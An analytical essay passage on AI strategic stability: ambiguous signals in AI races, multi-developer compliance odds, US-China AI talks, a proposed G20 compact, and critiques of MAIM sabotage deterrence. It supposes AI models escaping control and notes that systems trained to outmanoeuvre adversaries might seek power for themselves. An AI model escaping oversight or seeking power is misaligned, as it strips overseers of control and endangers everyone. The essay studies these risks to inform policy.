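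Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter, and his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Dobrynin later recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his telegrams to Moscow by bicycle. Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on the radio because diplomatic channels were too slow.

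In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, which opened that August. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone usually shown in films, because speech is harder to translate and easier to mishear. A faster line would have brought Khrushchev's first letter to Washington sooner, but it would not have explained why he asked for more in the second.

### Reading a training run

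AI developers' moves are harder to interpret than a naval blockade. A company that starts a much larger training run may be showing that it will keep racing whatever the danger, but it may also have found more customers or solved a safety problem that had held it back. In the last case, the run is less dangerous than its rivals fear.

Pauses are just as ambiguous. When OpenAI halted its most advanced work in September 2026, it waited five days before announcing the halt's full extent. A foreign intelligence agency that noticed the idle computers in the meantime could have attributed them to caution, a technical fault or a move to a secret site.

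A move is good evidence of resolve only if players without that resolve would rarely make it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the leading state is trying to pressure it. Suppose also that a state applying pressure would certainly expand its training, while a state with no such aim would do so 80% of the time, because larger models also make money. Seeing the expansion should then raise the rival's estimate only from 10% to 12%. A move that the leading state would make only 5% of the time without meaning to apply pressure, such as putting its nuclear forces on alert, would raise the estimate to 69%.

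Publicly dismissing every human reviewer would be closer to the nuclear alert. But there may be few moments when such a gesture would stand out. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand incremental steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. He is sceptical of brinkmanship strategies, partly because he sees no obvious threshold in a rival's progress and a high risk of misperception.

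Even a rival that notices the pressure may draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race, partly because the opponent may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. A leading state that accelerated to win a treaty could therefore persuade its rival that no treaty was possible.

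In one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables, a country gets 3 whether it races or holds back, as long as its opponent holds back. If the opponent races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even a slight suspicion that the opponent will race therefore makes racing the better choice. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking is enough for this result.

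### When several developers have to comply

Khrushchev could satisfy Kennedy's main demand by himself. Meeting a demand to slow down AI might require several developers to agree, and the chance that they all will falls quickly as their number grows. If five developers decide independently and each complies with probability 0.8, the chance that all five comply is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. With ten developers it is 11%. For all five to have an 80% chance of complying, each would have to be almost 96% likely to comply.

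Each developer's choice also depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose a threatener will take a step that brings a 3% chance of catastrophe unless all five developers accept a limit, and that each developer has a critical risk of 1%. If one developer thinks each of the others is 80% likely to comply, its own choice matters only in the 41% of cases in which all four do. Complying therefore removes 41% of the 3% risk, or about 1.2 percentage points, which is just above its critical risk, so it should comply. If it thinks each of the others is only 70% likely to comply, complying removes about 0.7 points and it should refuse. Doubt can then spread, because each developer that seems likely to refuse gives the others a reason to refuse too.

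The threatener could instead demand that any four of the five developers comply. If each has an 80% chance of complying, the threatener's chance of success would rise from 33% to 74%. But each developer could then hope to be the one that does not have to comply.

| How likely each of the other four is to comply | Risk removed by complying, if all five must | Risk removed by complying, if any four are enough |
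|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 80% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 95% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

If an agreement needs all five developers to comply, each has more reason to comply the more it trusts the others to do so. But when four are enough, a developer that is almost sure the others will comply has less reason to, because it can rely on their restraint without restricting itself. If several developers reason this way, the agreement fails.

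These figures assume that everybody has understood the demand. When Kennedy heard that a U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the crisis, he is said to have remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the phrase to MAIM, noting that its threats of sabotage work only on people who already believe in them. They also imagine a state that considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly concludes that its rival is training its most advanced system there. The state might make this mistake because the rival has begun to hide its work.

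The same danger applies to anyone who uses the risk of AI catastrophe as leverage. A developer might never hear the demand, or might mistake it for marketing. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding, the chance that at least one will is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. Whoever made the threat may well interpret that developer's failure to comply as defiance.

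A threat of AI catastrophe endangers everyone, including developers and governments from which the threatener has demanded nothing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also endangered much of the world, but most countries could do little except appeal for calm. Bystanders to an AI threat might be able to do more: another developer could speed up its own work in the hope of finishing first, or a government could raid the threatener's offices. Some bystanders might also think the threat was meant for them. If an American company used such a threat to put pressure on its American competitors, for example, Chinese officials could think it was aimed at China.

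### Are there really so many?

The obvious reply is that very few organisations can afford to develop frontier AI, and most of them obey either the US or the Chinese government to varying degrees. If those two governments can decide for everyone and each complies with probability 0.8, the chance that both comply is 64%, almost double the 33% for five developers deciding independently. Companies' decisions are also unlikely to be independent. The largest American developers endorsed a slower pace within a short time of each other in September 2026. If one decision determined what all five developers did, the chance of full compliance would be 80%.

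Kennedy and Khrushchev also simplified their problem by excluding others. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba without consulting Fidel Castro, and the Turkish government did not learn that the missiles on its territory were part of the bargain. The United States and China might likewise settle a dispute about their largest data centres without consulting anyone else.

The main difficulty for this reply is open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that many frontier models were open-weight, and took this as a sign that a real race to AGI had not begun. Nobody knows who has all the copies, so a threatener cannot address the holders and no government can promise that they will comply.

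How much the spread of open models matters depends on the danger. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see open models as less powerful but valuable for gaining influence around the world. Someone who runs a weaker model on a few rented machines probably could not automate AI research on the scale of the leading state, so the number of actors that matter for the treaty may be small. But a somewhat weaker model might be good enough to help design a pathogen, and an enormous number of people could misuse it.

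The number of actors may not stay small, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually let developers build systems more capable than today's best without huge data centres. They also cite the argument that catching up is easier than leading, since followers can train their own systems on a leading model's answers. So a threatener that could bargain with two governments today might later have to bargain with dozens of developers.

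### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Until the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had hardly any official contact on AI danger. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

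No official AI talks followed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this remarkable given how fast the technology was developing. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first round took place in September as part of trade consultations.

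After the two leaders' Washington summit later that month, their governments announced another round for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

The American and Chinese accounts of the dialogue used different names for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. The difference may be harmless, but a notice about a "super intelligence incident" could sound much more alarming than one about a fault in a chatbot.

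Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War's red telephone. In November it was still a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of it in those terms in a speech on the 10th. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not publicly explained who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert. They had also not announced a date for the November talks.

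These gaps matter more than the speed of the line. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event in the other for an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises the concern that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. For example, an official in Beijing who was notified at night that an American model had escaped would need to know whom to wake and what that person was allowed to decide.

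Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They do not limit either country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement.

### The Manchester Compact

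The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something broader on 30 November 2026. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can get AI to do what they intend, notice when it misbehaves and intervene.
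- Developers share their knowledge of the dangers with governments and the public, and promptly disclose any incidents.
- Independent experts can verify that developers' precautions are working.
- The public can trust that AI serves useful ends, such as science and medicine, and that malicious people cannot get hold of it.

The second guardrail would deal with part of the signalling problem. If OpenAI had to explain each pause promptly, fewer foreign officials would have to guess at the cause. Developers would also report to many governments, whereas the channel between Washington and Beijing would leave everyone else dependent on what those two chose to share. But a disclosure rule would reveal accidents better than intentions. A company could truthfully report the size and known risks of a new training run, and its rivals could still not know why the company had started it.

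Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on the proposal but needs the support of the United States and China. Eleven days before Burnham's announcement, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Trump might accept a compact limited to reporting incidents more readily than one with rules for developers.

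### Coercion or reassurance?

The nuclear hotline served both purposes in its first real crisis, the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop. He showed resolve separately, by moving American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

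An AI channel could help a threatener in the same limited way. The leading state could use it to explain that it was removing human reviewers on purpose, what it wanted, and when it would put them back, but the state would still have to remove the reviewers to be believed.

Threats would also make the channel less useful for emergencies. Suppose Washington uses it to press for a treaty and a month later reports that a dangerous model has escaped. Beijing would have to consider whether the report was true or another attempt to frighten it, just when both governments needed Beijing to act quickly. That suspicion would harm both, so they have good reason to keep demands out of the channel.

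Incident reports might help a threatener by convincing doubters that AI systems do escape control. But a government convinced of this might want stricter limits even if no one pressured it.

Mazarr would use official communication mainly for reassurance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they coordinate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and regards the promises as a base for further measures.

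The American and Chinese plans suit this purpose much better than coercion. A rival that signed the leading state's treaty would want proof that human reviewers had returned, and an incident channel without verification could not provide it. The independent experts in Burnham's proposal might. But experts with enough access to confirm the reviewers' return would also notice when a developer removed the reviewers, and could raise the alarm before the leading state gained any leverage.

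## Threats of sabotage as a substitute for AI risk

A state that wants to hold back a rival's AI research can threaten to disable the rival's project, rather than make its own research more dangerous by removing human reviewers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on such threats. MAIM is the leading attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI, and its name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction.

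### What MAIM proposes

A state with sole control of superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that no rival could resist, and even find a way around their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for example, that an American promise to use such power peacefully would reassure Russia. If the state lost control of its system, its rivals would also be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect great powers to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance before it succeeds, and think a state that foresees this will not make the bid.

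The argument also requires AI projects to be easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja believe they are, because the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. A developer that tried to protect everything would spend so much time and money that it would fall behind.

The possible responses escalate from covert interference in a particular project, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, to hostilities that reach beyond AI. A state that starts with covert interference gives its rival time to stop.

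Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime, meaning that it already holds whether or not states have agreed to it. They also recommend it. Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal blurred these two claims, and Delaney later separated them. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Someone could accept this prediction and still think the outcome terrible. Normative MAIM is the view that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other.

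There is little evidence yet that MAIM describes the present. In his April 2025 critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis asked why states were not already making such threats, apart from export controls. Mazarr observed in 2026 that neither American nor Chinese officials seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. States may therefore be able to sabotage each other's AI projects but not yet have a reason to do so.

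To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, tie their threats to specific security interests, and discuss red lines regularly. They also want governments to open data centres to inspection and avoid fortifying them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM might want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could move to one they can verify.

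### Where the leverage comes from

In AI risk manipulation, the target has to fear an AI catastrophe, whereas under MAIM the state making the threat has to fear one, because otherwise it would have no good reason to attack.

Suppose China thinks an American AI project has a 20% chance of ruining China, through domination or loss of control, and values that outcome at −1,000. Sabotage would halve this chance but bring a 2% risk of a war valued at −2,000. It would then reduce China's expected loss from the project by 100 and add an expected loss of 40 from war, so the threat is believable. If China put the chance of ruin at only 4%, sabotage would reduce the first loss by 20 and still add 40 from war, so Washington could ignore the threat.

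Even if the American government is sure that its AI systems are safe, it may hold back because it knows that China fears them. MAIM therefore avoids one problem with AI risk manipulation, which is that the target might not believe in the danger.

China would decide whether the United States lost its project, so this part of the threat does not depend on chance in the way Schelling's theory requires. But attacking a nuclear-armed country also brings some risk of a wider war that neither side fully controls. China's leverage comes from the danger of losing the project and the danger of war. The risk of AI catastrophe is China's reason for acting, and that risk should fall if the threat works.

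China's two possible motives call for different concessions. If China fears loss of control, the United States might satisfy it by keeping people in charge of the research and admitting inspectors. If China fears domination, even a well-supervised American superintelligence would be a threat, and China would want a slower pace or a share of the results. One defender of MAIM, commenting on the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, counts stealing a model's weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft might ease China's fear of domination, but it would leave two countries with a system that could escape control.

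### What a state loses by carrying on

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in a 2025 essay that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state that halts its project loses much the same thing as one that carries on and is attacked, so it might as well carry on, since the attack may fail or never come.

The critical-risk formula shows how serious this objection is when successful sabotage replaces disaster. Suppose completing the project is worth 100 to a state and stopping is worth 0. If successful sabotage would also waste money and time worth 10, the state should continue unless the chance of it exceeds 100/110, or about 91%.

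| What the state loses if sabotage succeeds | Chance of sabotage needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| Only the project | 100% |
| The project and 10 in wasted money and time | 91% |
| The project and 100 in damage beyond AI | 50% |
| The project, 10 in waste, and a 5% chance of a war worth −4,000 | 32% |

MIRI's critique gives reasons to doubt that sabotage could be anywhere near 91% reliable. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version of a model. Even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. Even physical strikes had not halted AI development in any scenario he had encountered. These exercises are a small sample, and they reflect what the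 players and organisers thought plausible.

If sabotage only causes delays, a state that wants to deter its rival has to threaten more than the project. Abecassis describes this as a move from denial, which makes an act likely to fail, to punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable. Because the prize could be permanent dominance, he expects MAIM to require punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and to carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. In the table, adding a small chance of a terrible war deters the rival more than the loss of money and time does.

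Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. If states threaten sabotage mainly against fully automated research, a determined rival may choose a less risky method. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it kept fortifying its project and refused to negotiate after several milder responses, other states would know its intentions were hostile and could justify harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting all this would pursue superintelligence at any cost.

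Their point about less risky methods is good. Suppose the rival could use a slower, supervised method worth 40, which nobody threatened to sabotage. It would then lose 60 instead of 100 by giving up automated research, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter it would fall from 91% to 55% (60/110). An agreement for both countries to slow down could have the same effect, because each would get something for stopping. Their point about fortification is weaker, because a state may fortify its data centres either to help it dominate the world or because its rivals keep threatening to attack them.

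### Preemption and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. States know what counts as an attack, can see it coming and can tell who launched it. Their retaliatory forces would survive an attack and reach their targets. It is very hard to lose control of the weapons, and everyone understands the situation. They find that MAIM lacks some of these features and may lack the rest.

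Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most such criticisms hold MAIM to the wrong standard. MAIM relies on preemption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, because it acts before its rival has the decisive weapon. The rival can also fear losing its project without knowing who would sabotage it.

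A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A government considering sabotage may still be able to save itself, while one deciding whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack has already lost most of what it wanted to protect.

Wildeford and Delaney think, though, that fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat as evidence that deterrence works without precise red lines. If the threat works as well as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, it could also deter a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project.

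China could reduce the risk of retaliation by hiding its role, but it would then struggle to communicate its demand. The lower steps of the ladder are meant to show growing alarm, but American engineers who found an unexplained fault could not tell from it who was alarmed or what the saboteur wanted.

Mazarr, restating the RAND objections in 2026, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. Delaney is less sceptical that sabotage is feasible, because the computing power for advanced AI is still concentrated in relatively few places. The two are partly applying different tests, since a state may be able to delay its rival's leading project without being able to destroy the rival's whole AI industry.

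A saboteur also has to know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat. Spies could supply the first information, although Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers casts doubt on how much they would learn. Otherwise, a state would have to threaten unrelated assets until its rival let inspectors in. Abecassis points out that states have reason to resist such blackmail, and that the state making the threat would have to check very carefully whatever it was shown.

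Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War stability. Both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, states would have to stay ready to strike first, often on ambiguous evidence. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A vulnerable AI project is like a missile sitting in the open, because a rival fears what it could do later and has a chance to destroy it now. MAIM's supporters could answer that nuclear stability also relied on vulnerability, since neither superpower could protect its cities. But neither could defend itself by attacking the other's cities, because destroying them would not stop retaliation.

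### Delaney's three premises

Delaney turns the prediction into three premises and estimates how likely each is. He assumes the United States leads in AI and China makes the threats, though the argument would also work with the roles reversed. The argument might even fit Russia better than China, since Russia has little hope of competing in AI.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
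2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

In support of the second premise, Delaney argues that China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty once nobody could resist American power. Washington might try to reassure China by training American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build models without this rule, but it might be unwilling to accept such a firm constraint. Against the premise, China might fear retaliation, or expect to keep up by copying or stealing American models. Attacks on another country's civilian data centres are far outside accepted behaviour, although Delaney notes that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in the 1930s.

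For the third, he thinks the American public cares much less about dominating the world than about avoiding nuclear war. China would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return, which would make a deal easier. A president could present a slowdown as a response to American safety concerns, much as Kennedy kept private his assurance about the missiles in Turkey. But hawks might treat any concession as weakness, or officials might think China was bluffing, since it did not act on many of its past "final warnings".

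Multiplying the estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney justifies this by treating the premises as "largely independent". He does not need that assumption, because he words each later estimate as conditional on the earlier premises being true, and such estimates can be multiplied even if the premises are closely connected. If he had made each estimate without assuming the other premises, the chance that all three are true could be anything from 0% to 60%.

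The wording matters because Delaney himself says that the third premise affects the second: China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose that, when China fears domination, there is a 60% chance that the American government would back down if attacked. Suppose also that China can partly tell, and attacks 80% of the time when the government would back down and 30% of the time when it would not. China then attacks 60% of the time overall (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), just as Delaney estimates. But the United States backs down in 80% of those attacks, which raises the combined chance from 25% to about 34%.

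The premises also don't match the conclusion. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But he defines the second premise to include a delay of that length, so the chance of such a delay follows from the first two premises alone and is 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China attacks *and* the United States then backs down.

Neither figure includes the case in which deterrence works best. If Washington expected China to attack and itself to back down afterwards, it might not race at all, or at least not visibly. China would then never have to attack, so the second premise would be false even though the threat had succeeded.

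These corrections matter less than the uncertainty in the estimates, which are one researcher's judgments. If all three were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 15%; if ten points higher, 39%. Delaney's reasoning supports taking MAIM seriously as a possibility, but anyone planning to rely on it would need much better odds.

### From sabotage to brinkmanship

A contest over sabotage could turn into nuclear brinkmanship. Suppose the United States prepares to automate the last part of its AI research, and China disrupts the project and demands that the work stop. The United States repairs the damage and warns that it will respond to another attack with military force. China puts some of its missile forces on alert, and American ships move closer to its coast. Neither government wants a war, but each step makes an accident or a misjudgment more dangerous.

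This crisis would meet the conditions for brinkmanship much better than a threat to cause an AI catastrophe. War would hurt both countries, and both governments know what nuclear weapons do. They could raise and lower alert levels in steps, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. Halting the project would remove China's reason to fight. The dispute would be over AI, as the Cuban crisis was over missiles, and the shared danger would be nuclear war.

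The steps would also be easier to interpret than a larger training run, since an openly acknowledged attack on a data centre has few innocent explanations. Delaney thinks China could move up the ladder gradually to overcome suspicions that it was bluffing.

The greatest difficulty is judging what defeat would mean. With the earlier values of 10 for winning and −990 for disaster, now a nuclear war, each government's critical risk depends on how bad it thinks yielding would be.

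| What yielding is worth | Critical risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −20 | 3% |
| −100 | 11% |
| −500 | 51% |
| −900 | 91% |

If American leaders see a shared, slower pace as a mild disappointment worth −20, while Chinese leaders expect an American superintelligence to be worth −500 to them, China should be willing to hold out far longer. Delaney's third premise describes roughly this situation. If each government thinks that yielding would lead to its subjugation, both might accept even odds of nuclear war.

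Leaders would have to choose a row in the table by guessing what a system that does not yet exist could do. A single intelligence report might lead them to choose a row several places away. Abecassis thinks this uncertainty could make governments more cautious or push them to assume the worst and act first. He doubts that either China or the United States would settle for an equal position, because China aims to match or overtake the United States and the United States aims to stay ahead.

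### The risk of war with and without MAIM

*The Manhattan Trap* explains why a government might attack even though it feared nuclear war. It might think it could keep the conflict small by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. If it believed a limited attack could wipe out its rival's lead, it might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Milder options could therefore make an attack more likely, which would be a problem for MAIM because its escalation ladder is partly meant to provide them.

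The paper also describes a dilemma for a racing state. If rivals can steal its research, they will keep up and the race will bring it little advantage. If they can't, they may see force as the only way to stop it. Tight security also concentrates the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage. In one war game the paper cites, countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Abecassis's exercises more often produced a long, slow contest of sabotage. Both results come from games, but together they suggest that the outcome depends largely on whether the country that is behind thinks sabotage is still working.

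Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that future AI projects may be much better protected, including by AI systems that find and fix security flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer had much effect, MAIM would depend on threats to fire missiles at data centres. Some rivals might have to rely on these threats sooner than others, since cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage even in wars between capable states. Since developers may eventually not need huge data centres, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to slow AI development for a while rather than stop it permanently.

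But racing without MAIM could lead to nuclear war too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI might help one country find another's missiles and submarines, which would weaken the second-strike forces that discourage a first strike. Swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command systems, and military AI could leave leaders less time to think. A race would increase these dangers by giving governments less time for negotiation and safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know whether MAIM or a race would bring the higher risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for such dangers, and they are right that the incentive to attack would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But they still have to show that announcing the threats in advance makes attacks less likely, and there is little evidence that it does.

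MAIM might also affect the chance of losing control of AI. If it slowed AI development, researchers would have more time to make systems safe. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that governments trying to deter each other might train AI systems to outmanoeuvre and overpower a human adversary, and such systems could be more likely to seek power for themselves. They leave open which effect would be larger.

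Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and defending AI facilities so that no attacker could expect to get away with a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. This approach is almost the opposite of MAIM, which needs projects to stay visible and vulnerable.

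Resilience would remove the temptation to sabotage an AI project, but it would not reassure a rival that expected to be conquered once the project succeeded. That rival might give up or move straight to military threats. Mazarr's answer is that he expects gradual, uneven progress, with no single moment at which a country has to attack or submit. If he is right, states can safely protect their AI projects and wait. But if automated research produced a sudden leap, strong defences against sabotage could leave a frightened rival with missiles as its only effective threat.
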